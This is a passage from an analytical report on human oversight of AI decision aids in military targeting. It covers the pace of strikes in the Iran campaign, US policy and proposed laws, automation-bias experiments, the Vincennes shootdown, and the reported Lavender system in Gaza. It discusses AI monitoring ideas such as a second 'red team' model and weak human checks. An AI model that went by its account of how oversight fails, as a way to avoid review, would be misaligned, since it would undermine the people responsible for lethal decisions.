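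The crew also had a strong reason not to wait, because they could have been killed if the dot had been an anti-radiation missile and they had held fire. Central Command concluded that they had fired in perceived self-defence and had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement. If that is right, disciplining the crew would not have prevented another accident, because the procedures allowed them to fire.

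The board recommended more operator oversight and control, along with changes to the software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to the identification system and safe return corridors for aircraft. These other measures may matter more than the extra control. An operator who had gained the power to stop a launch, but still saw the same misleading icon and had the same minute to decide, might well have let it proceed. The board cautioned that the data were often insufficient to establish the exact causes.

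Despite the accidents, on-the-loop control may be the better choice when missiles arrive faster than people can assess them and few friendly aircraft are nearby, because waiting for approval could then cause more deaths than it prevents. The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

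### How much time a campaign leaves for each target

An incoming missile determines how long a Patriot crew has to decide. In an air campaign, the attacker has more control over the pace. If approval teams work around the clock and share the targets equally, the average time for each target is:

minutes per target = 1,440 × number of teams ÷ targets per day

The number of approval teams in this table is invented, and so is the half-hour review.

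| Targets in 24 hours | Time per target with one team | Time per target with ten teams | Teams needed for 30 minutes per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 minutes | 14.4 minutes | 21 |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 2.9 minutes | 105 |

The lowest pace is the average for the war with Iran, based on the official figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days. The middle pace is that of the first day, when US forces struck 1,000 targets, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). Lyngaas reported that Michael Kurilla, the retired general who ran the 2025 bombing campaign against Iran, said Central Command had built a system that could handle over 1,000 targets every 24 hours.

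The highest figure comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about military AI. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she says that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. These figures measure the system's capacity to process potential targets, not the number of strikes that commanders approved.

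War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That would be true if one team made every decision in turn, but armed forces delegate approval to several commanders, who can work at the same time. Adding teams can allow more time for each review, provided there are enough qualified people. At 5,000 targets a day, however, half-hour reviews would require 105 teams on duty at all times, or about 315 across three shifts.

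Staff also prepare many targets beforehand, especially fixed ones such as air bases, so they do only part of the scrutiny on the day. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 targets have complete folders and need only a five-minute check. Those checks take 4,000 of the ten teams' 14,400 minutes, which leaves 52 minutes for each of the other 200 targets. With 5,000 targets in the same proportions, the short checks alone would take 20,000 minutes, more than the teams have.

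Preparing a target folder in advance helps only if the folder is still accurate. Five minutes may be enough to confirm that last week's surveillance still holds, but not to discover that part of a naval compound became a school years ago. In a rapid campaign, staff may have to choose which old folders to review for longer, and they will not always know which ones need it most.

Manson also describes a US Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came to accept it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little indication of why the system had flagged them. This is one man's experience, and accepting a potential target does not approve a strike on it. Accepting most of them quickly may have been sensible if nearly all were genuine, but he had little means of recognising the exceptions. Officers at later stages may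 also assume that he examined each target, and so spend less time on it.

Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker who chooses a faster method cannot use the resulting lack of time to excuse a failure to take precautions. This argument is persuasive when forces could spread the same strikes over a week with little disadvantage. It is less persuasive when the targets are missile launchers that would fire in the meantime, because slowing down would put other people at risk. But even in a campaign that has to begin quickly, commanders can strike the launchers first and spend longer reviewing less urgent targets, such as warehouses.

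### What US policy requires

The main US policy on human control is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has not defined "appropriate", and American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the term was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

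The directive does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person may assess the operational environment and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that, contrary to several news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, so a pure decision aid largely falls outside it. Software that recommends bombing a barracks is not a weapon system if a pilot then drops an ordinary guided bomb. Nor is the bomb an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target, even if that took only one click on a recommendation. The directive therefore gives little guidance on how carefully that person must examine the recommendation.

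The boundary is less clear when software passes a target directly to a weapon. According to Just Security, it is also unclear how the directive would classify "agentic" systems, which could plan and execute several steps on their own. Lyngaas notes that the Pentagon's 2020 guidelines on AI also call for appropriate levels of judgement, so some policy still applies to decision aids. The commander's legal duties apply whatever software is used.

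On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days to take account of AI's growing capabilities. His memorandum called for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one.

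Other Pentagon policies encourage commanders to use more AI. The department's 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" approach, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). In January, Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026). Under that wording, a supplier could not require stricter human review than the law does.

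In April 2026 the Pentagon also approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine but did not publish it, so the 2018 edition is still the latest public one. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, based on a copy its reporters reviewed, describes a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter envisages a change from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would be a move from in-the-loop to on-the-loop control. Software that started an attack this way would no longer be a decision aid, because a person would no longer have to make the decision.

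The same doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and says automation does not replace human thinking. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The doctrine's chapter concerns future systems, so both accounts could be accurate. But the official's assurance of a human in the loop covers only "critical" decisions, and an early choice of which buildings to list may not count as one.

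### What Congress has enacted and proposed

The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the latest in force, contains no general rule on AI targeting. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of waiving requirements of Directive 3000.09 and give the reason and duration. These notices concern autonomous weapons, so they would not reveal how an officer used Maven. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* confirms that Congress has not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability.

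Bills for the 2027 fiscal year would go further. The House Armed Services Committee's version would have the Pentagon revise the directive to cover mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst called this a "big change". The Senate committee's version largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill that covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons. It would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law.

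According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate draft would also require systems to let people intervene or terminate an action, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. Investigators could use such records to compare what the software recommended with what the reviewer knew. The draft assigns testing to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds, which may make the rules harder to enforce.

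Neither bill had become law by mid-November. The House had passed its version in July, but the Senate had not taken up its own, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Congress must start again.

### International commitments

International rules also concentrate on autonomous weapons, but the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision aids as well. It asks states to train the people who use or approve these systems, but it is not legally binding. Human Rights Watch criticises it and similar commitments for using abstract language about responsibility without specifying what existing law requires.

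For the United Nations' informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, Human Rights Watch proposed an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put safeguards in place. The safeguards would include limits on speed and scale to keep the work within what users can mentally handle. A moratorium would prevent hurried approval of AI recommendations, but it would also remove any warnings about civilians that the same systems might provide.

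Governments have debated autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. According to Just Security, a group of government experts began meeting in 2016 and was still discussing draft text in 2025, partly because its members disagreed over definitions. If an eventual agreement covers only weapons that attack without human intervention, it will not cover decision aids. A state could then avoid the rules by keeping an approval step that takes two seconds. To prevent this, the experts would have to define human intervention as well as require it.

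### Speed, approval and a different kind of oversight

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a June statement that the department was giving commanders better information faster "while keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to Bloomberg. Speed can save lives, for example when a commander destroys a launcher before it fires at a city. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI might also prevent mistakes, for instance by automatically comparing targets with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review.

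In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio reported that witnesses argued that having a person press an approval button does not prove human control if that person lacks the time and information to challenge the system. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from campaign groups, research institutes and a university, but no serving commander who could describe how approvals work in practice.

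Both sides could be right, because a person can formally make every decision and still have no practical way to notice a bad recommendation. To find out how often this happens, investigators would need to know how long reviews take, what other evidence reviewers look at, and whether the recommendations they reject are wrong more often than those they accept. The Pentagon has published no such figures for the Iran campaign.

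A War on the Rocks article proposes redesigning oversight instead of slowing everything down. It argues that no military can keep its present form of review and also benefit fully from AI's speed, so allied governments should agree now on which judgements must remain human, and use AI to improve the review itself. It suggests a "live red team", a second AI system that continuously looks for legal, ethical and strategic objections to the targets the first system recommends.

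One judgement the article would leave to people is whether a lawful strike is wise. In its example, forces have positively identified an enemy commander, and the estimated civilian harm is within the limits. But he is in talks with a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end the talks. A red team that had been given this information could remind the commander of it, but could not decide how much the chance of a ceasefire was worth.

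The main advantage of a red team would be to direct scarce time to doubtful targets. Suppose again that ten teams have 1,000 targets, of which 30 are wrong, and that the second system objects to 100 targets, including 20 of the wrong ones. If the teams spend five minutes on each of the other 900, they have 99 minutes for each target with an objection, instead of the 14.4 they would have if they divided their time equally. They could then obtain new surveillance for many of those 100 targets. But the ten wrong targets without an objection would get only five minutes each.

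The result depends on how well the second, red-team system finds the first one's mistakes. Systems trained on the same database can share its errors, so the red-team system needs different data, and testers need to measure how many known errors it catches. Reviewers would also have to avoid treating a lack of objections as approval. If they stopped examining the 900 targets without objections, forces would strike the ten wrong ones among them even though a person had approved each strike.

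## Over-reliance and unwarranted distrust: what experiments and accidents show

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when a reviewer stops examining a target because a second system flagged no problem. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a school that the software has labelled a barracks. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, staff may not look for protected sites near the target if the map shows none, even though the hospital next door may be missing from the database.

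Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than human judgement. It can also lead to civilian deaths, for example if a commander dismisses a model's correct report that families have moved into a building. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that both the Political Declaration on military AI and the draft UN text on autonomous weapons ask states to counter automation bias. They suggest that aversion gets less attention partly because people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action.

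The same officer can rely too much on a model in some cases and distrust it without good reason in others, for instance by accepting its labels on recently changed buildings, where it is often wrong, and overruling it on unchanged ones, where it is nearly always right.

### Why a more accurate aid can make people less careful

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. One likely reason is that checking an accurate aid rarely reveals a mistake. A hypothetical officer who checks every recommendation from an aid that is wrong 10 per cent of the time would find a mistake about once in ten checks. If the aid were wrong only 1 per cent of the time, finding one would take about 100 checks. At five minutes per check, that is more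 than eight hours, and many people would start to check less carefully.

Commanders should not prefer a less accurate aid just because officers catch more of its mistakes. Suppose that in 1,000 recommendations the less accurate aid makes 100 mistakes and the more accurate one makes 10. If the officer catches 60 of the less accurate aid's mistakes and none of the other's, 40 mistakes get through with the less accurate aid and 10 with the more accurate one. Forces hit fewer wrong targets with the more accurate aid, even though the officer's checks no longer contribute anything.

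If the enemy changes its tactics and the better aid's error rate rises from 1 to 10 per cent, an officer who no longer checks its estimates will let through all 100 mistakes in every 1,000, and may be slow to notice that the aid has become less accurate.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, took an online survey in which they had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They began with five practice rounds, in which they had no time limit and learned whether each answer was right.

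In the ten test rounds, the cadets had seven or ten seconds, and some of the aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden. After they answered, the survey usually showed them advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing and training. Whatever the description, the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. The cadets could then keep their answer or change it.

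Two of the researchers had run the same experiment in 2022 with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. They compared the cadets with the 702 of those adults who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results cover only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
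| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The predictions in the last row come from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. They are about twice as high as the raw rates, mainly because the regression uses only the 870 trials in which the advice was wrong. The raw rates appear to count mistakes as a share of all the trials analysed, including those with correct advice, in which nobody could make this mistake.

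A rough check supports this explanation. If the advice was wrong in half of the cadets' 516 trials, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 out of 258, or 7.8 per cent. On the same assumption, the public followed it in 143 out of 796, or 18 per cent. The predicted rates are therefore the better guide to how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

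The figures for right advice need even more care. The reported rejection rate was almost half in both groups, but it appears to include participants whose first answer was already right. The researchers counted participants as following advice only if they changed an answer to match it, and these participants had nothing to change.

Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. If they did as well in the easier test rounds, about 59 of their 258 first answers were wrong when the advice was right, and they changed 29, about half. The public got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right. On the same assumption, about 382 of their 796 first answers were wrong when the advice was right, and they changed 78, about a fifth. The test rounds were harder than practice, so the true numbers probably differ. But the two groups could have nearly identical rates of "aversion" even though the cadets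 were much more willing to accept a correction they needed.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in a first answer. Such confidence was also reasonable, because the advice was right only half the time and a cadet who could identify 77 per cent of the aircraft alone would have done best to ignore it. The cadets did not know how often the advice was wrong, and a military aid that performed so badly would probably not stay in service. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people treat unreliable advice than of whether they would use reliable advice well.

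It also does not establish why the cadets did better. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and they scored higher than the public on knowledge of it. They also tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public tended to agree. But in the regression, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who followed wrong advice. Military training may have helped in some other way, or West Point may attract people who are harder to sway. Timing may also have mattered, because the public answered three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used chatbots.

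The cadets also had only a few seconds to classify a drawing, whereas a commander has a target folder, a staff and a legal adviser. Participants could change an answer only after seeing advice, so the survey could not measure errors of omission. The results are encouraging, but they cover only one kind of mistake in one group of future officers.

The full survey of 9,000 adults suggests that a little knowledge of AI can increase reliance on it. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 19 per cent among people least familiar with AI, 29 per cent among those with more familiarity, and 22 per cent among the most familiar. These changes include corrections as well as mistakes. Still, the pattern gives armed forces reason to doubt that a short introduction to AI will make staff more critical of it.

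### When people cannot check the answer

People deferred much more often in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants played a simulated drone operator and saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a randomly chosen answer, and participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile.

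The 135 laboratory participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot's answer differed from theirs, and the 423 online participants did so in 67.3 per cent. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent before participants heard the robot to 53.8 per cent after it contradicted them. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Participants could have avoided the whole loss by ignoring the robot, which had introduced itself as fallible.

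These results differ from the West Point study's partly because the studies counted cases differently. Holbrook and colleagues looked only at cases of disagreement, while some of the people who received wrong advice about aircraft had already given the same wrong answer. But that is unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 18 and about 60 per cent. A better explanation is that people could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas the drone operators had to rely on a fading memory of an image. Those who changed their answers had been less confident in them from the start.

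Officers who cannot check an aid's answer against another source are in a similar position to these participants. If the live video is poor and nobody can reach troops near the target, even a conscientious officer may defer to the label on the screen and will have little reason to think deferring is a mistake.

People also became more confident when the robot agreed with them, by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its answers were random and so provided no evidence. A model that merely repeats the target database could likewise raise a commander's confidence without adding evidence.

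More hopefully, participants were less likely to change their answer when they had identified civilians than when they had identified enemies, which suggests that they took the simulated deaths seriously. But the task did not resemble real targeting, and the participants were university students and members of the public. They never learned whether their earlier answers had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing, a problem shared by commanders who seldom hear who was inside a building.

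### What officers say about trust

Senior officers seem more sceptical when researchers ask for their opinions. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated hypothetical military AI systems that varied in nine ways, including precision, autonomy, expected casualties and regulation. This design, a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature changes the rating.

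In the survey, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a person and the AI shared control, and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling by 0.31 between the lowest and highest levels. One officer wrote that they would "never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is".

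These ratings do not show how the same officers would respond to a recommendation with ten minutes left. The Army targeter who ended up clicking "accept" on one potential target after another had also been sceptical at first. The officers may also have meant different things by trust. Someone who gives a low rating to a system that kills many civilians may believe it works as designed but object to what it does.

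Advice can change a person's values as well as their view of the facts. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with about 4 million.

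When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human changed their answer. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Just over half of the 30 returned to their original answer. Some might have changed their answers without advice, but every cadet received it, so there was no comparison group to show how many.

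This dilemma had no correct option, so following the advice was not automation bias in the strict sense. The result still matters for aids that recommend courses of action, because a recommendation to strike includes a judgement about how much civilian lives count against military gain. These cadets were nearly as willing to abandon such a judgement as to adopt it. If officers are similar, the last recommendation before a decision may have more influence than it deserves, whether it comes from software or a colleague.

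### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

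The US Department of Defense's official report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), gives a different account. It contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty and reviews by his superiors. In one review, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. He said that this remained a matter for human judgement, and that the sensors had given no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14.

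Aegis correctly recorded the airliner's altitude as it climbed. But when the plane was between 15 and 12 miles away, a crew member began to report that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. Three others supported him, although it is unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently. The investigators could not explain how the crew came to believe the opposite of what the data showed.

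The crew also trusted a transponder reading that may have come from another aircraft. Transponders answer a radio query with a code, and an operator's console registered one that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. He announced an F-14, although the airliner was not transmitting that code. He had set the console to query the area around Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. The query area did not automatically move with the airliner, so the console may have picked up a different aircraft.

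The Vincennes crew therefore failed to use accurate data and probably relied on a misleading signal. They are likelier to have seen what they expected than to have shown "algorithm aversion". They were in a gun battle with Iranian boats and had been warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday, and nothing in the Defense Department's account suggests that they distrusted Aegis. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their software, whereas the Vincennes crew had to piece together an answer from several instruments and one another's reports, and a wrong report could spread before anyone checked it against the screen.

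Crowe doubted that these mistakes decided the outcome. Without the F-14 label, the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile", because it had left a shared military airfield, was heading for the ship and did not answer repeated warnings. The captain had less than five minutes to decide, and he gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. But Crowe, who concluded that the captain had no other prudent choice, was a naval officer reviewing other naval officers. One officer on board had suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and that suggestion might have carried more weight if a screen had clearly shown the aircraft climbing.

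Crowe proposed that the ship's large display show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, so that nobody would have to work it out from changing numbers. He also wanted a senior member of the team to confirm or correct important reports, especially ones that changed the tactical picture just before the captain fired. With both measures, the captain would have relied less on one person's report. These recommendations did not depend on whether the crew trusted machines too much or too little.

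### What reduces each error

Under many proposals for reducing automation bias, people make their own judgement before they see the machine's. This gives them an answer to compare with the advice and records where the two differ. But participants in both the aircraft and the drone experiments answered first, and the drone operators still reversed most of the answers that the robot contradicted. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so neither can show whether answering first helped.

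Better evidence comes from a study by Buçinca and colleagues, which Holbrook and colleagues cite. In it, "cognitive forcing", or making people think before they accept an AI's answer, reduced overtrust when they planned healthy meals. Designers can do this by delaying the advice or showing it only on request. These studies did not test whether this would work for targeting. A measure against automation bias could also increase algorithm aversion, because people who have committed themselves to an answer may be slower to accept a good correction.

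Stating how reliable an aid is could reduce both errors, if people use the information. The West Point cadets did, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. In the full survey, the description also made less difference to people who distrusted AI in general.

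However, the advice in these experiments was equally unreliable under either description. The cadets were right to care about testing, but the description misled them. Armed forces that want staff to rely on an aid's stated accuracy must therefore measure it under the conditions in which staff will use the aid. A model may do much worse than its average on recently changed buildings, so a separate accuracy figure for them would help an officer judge when to look again.

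Because people check an aid less when it is always right, trainers could insert known mistakes into an exercise, record who notices them and then explain how they could have been spotted. The evidence that this would help is indirect, because the cadets' practice rounds taught them how good they were at the task, but not when the adviser failed. In the full survey, people who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. In the smaller comparison with the cadets, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice.

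Showing people an aid's failures can also make them distrust it too much. Lushenko cites research in which high initial trust in AI declined as users experienced errors and poor performance. An officer who has seen ten staged mistakes in a morning may start to overrule a system that makes one a month. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling staff how common each kind of failure is and by including cases in which the aid is right and the obvious human answer is wrong. Recording how often each officer's objections prove correct, as Meehl suggested for experts who overrule formulas, would also help those who distrust the aid too much.

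This training can also go out of date. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. Staff who have learned that a model confuses fuel trucks with missile launchers may keep looking for that mistake after an update has replaced it with another.

Explanations of AI advice have a mixed record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that they brought no significant benefit on average. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, in which the most effective designs made people think critically about an answer and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

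The difference may lie in whether an explanation gives the officer something to check. "The model relied on three trucks in an image from 4 May" lets the officer check whether the trucks are still there, whereas "The model is 97 per cent confident because the building resembles known barracks" mostly repeats the conclusion. A language model can write either kind fluently and may also give a reason that played no part in its answer, so staff also need a link to the underlying image or report.

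Making an aid seem less human appears to reduce deference to it only slightly. In the online drone experiment, participants reversed 67.9 per cent of the identifications that an expressive humanoid contradicted, and 65.1 per cent of those that a plain machine contradicted in a text box. Military software without a friendly manner could still produce most of the same deference.

### When over-reliance is an instruction

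These remedies assume that people over-rely on an aid because of their own habits or beliefs. But Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation could instruct staff, through its standard procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They attribute that error to decisions higher up, not to the operator's bias.

Suppose a headquarters orders analysts to treat any label with a score above 0.95 as confirmed, because such labels were nearly always right in testing. In a district with few military buildings, a larger share of these labels will be wrong, and an analyst who follows the order will accept them all. A better-trained analyst might suspect many of them, but would have to accept them or disobey.

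An organisation can have the same effect without a written order, for example by setting a daily number of targets that leaves no time for checks. Training staff about automation bias would not give them that time. In an investigation, they may then look careless or gullible, although they worked as their superiors expected.

To look for the cause, investigators can compare people who work under the same procedure. If some analysts catch an aid's mistakes and others with the same time and information do not, training may help. If nearly all let the same mistakes through, the procedure is the more likely cause. The experiments described here cannot test this, because each participant worked alone with an adviser and was free to ignore it. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with teams, in which researchers could vary the instructions as well as the advice.

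A commander who sets such a procedure has decided how far to rely on the aid before anyone has seen a target. Lower-ranking officers may approve each strike, but they can't correct that decision unless the procedure lets them question the label.

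## Two contested cases: target recommendations in Gaza and the school strike in Minab

Six Israeli intelligence officers have described such a procedure from the first months of the war in Gaza. They spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published their account of how the army used AI to choose people to bomb. Israel's military disputes much of what they said.

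### Lavender and the Gospel

The Gospel proposes buildings as targets and Lavender proposes people. Israel had used AI to speed up targeting before the war. Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff until January 2023, said that during the 2021 fighting in Gaza the army's targeting unit produced 100 new targets a day with such tools, compared with about 50 a year in the past.

According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It looked for features that known militants shared, such as changing phones often or being in a WhatsApp group with another militant. At one point it had marked about 37,000 people. Commanders chose the score above which a person counted as a suspect, and lowering it produced more names. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers,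 in which case the model may have learned to score rescue workers as fighters.

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had classified 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then let staff adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence for each person. Reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Because the armed groups have few if any women in their ranks, this check could detect that a militant's phone had passed to his sister, but not that it had passed to his brother.

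Checking a sample was a reasonable way to test the system. But the result applied only to the cut-off score in use at the time, and the share of wrong names would normally rise if commanders lowered the cut-off. The staff checked the names against intelligence files, which can also be wrong.

The officers said the army usually attacked these men at home, often at night, and used another system, called "Where's Daddy?", to signal when a target had returned to his house. The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior suspect, and on several occasions allowed more than 100 for a senior commander. To estimate how many people were in a house, software reduced the number of residents before the war by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left, so a house of ten people counted as five if half the neighbourhood was thought to have left.

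That method can give the right total for a neighbourhood and still be wrong for the houses the army hits. Suppose five of ten houses are empty and the other five still hold ten people each. The software would estimate five people per house, which gives the correct total of 50. But if the army strikes when a suspect has just come home, it will usually hit one of the full houses, and the estimate will be half the true number.

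The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for a separate investigation, published in December 2024. It reported that, within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, an order let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The limits had usually been far lower in previous wars in Gaza. It also described a crude statistical model that estimated how many civilians were present mainly from phone use across the wider neighbourhood. Some strikes took place hours after anyone had last located the target. In November 2023, the army halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger to kill a low-ranking militant who posed no immediate threat.

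### What the Israeli military denies

In 2024 the Israeli military said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people forces could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

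This disagreement is partly about words, since software that combines intelligence about a person and produces a score could be called a database or an AI system. It is also about a question of fact, which is whether analysts really examined each target independently. A written procedure may have required them to do so while the number of names left them no time for it. This could be checked against logs of how long each review took and which files the reviewer opened, but those logs are not public.

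The higher casualty limits are better established than the 20-second reviews. The military acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, although it said its forces had kept to the law. The review time and the 10 per cent error rate come from +972's anonymous sources. The Washington Post, also in December 2024, reported that senior officers had debated the quality of AI-derived intelligence, and that an internal audit had found some language software had misunderstood Arabic slang. The military told the Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

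In August 2025 the Guardian and +972 reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters made up about 17 per cent. The Israeli military said the figures were incorrect. Even if they are right, they do not give Lavender's error rate, because they cover deaths from every kind of attack and leave out any fighters whom Israeli intelligence had not identified by name.

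### Whether the software or the limits did more harm

If the officers' account is right, the person approving a strike relied on a name from a list, a quick check of the target's sex and a casualty figure scaled from pre-war records. Analysts could have learned more by reading the intelligence behind the score, and the officers said that in previous operations the army had watched homes to see who was inside.

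Some people think the problem was less the software than the number of civilian deaths that commanders accepted. An invented example shows why this is plausible. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, each killing one suspect and five bystanders, and 100 of the suspects are really civilians. Misidentification would then account for 100 civilian deaths, compared with 5,000 deaths among bystanders.

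| Change | Strikes | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5,100 |
| The software identifies every suspect correctly | 900 | 4,500 |
| Stricter limits reduce bystander deaths to one per strike | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| The army carries out half as many strikes | 500 | 2,550 |

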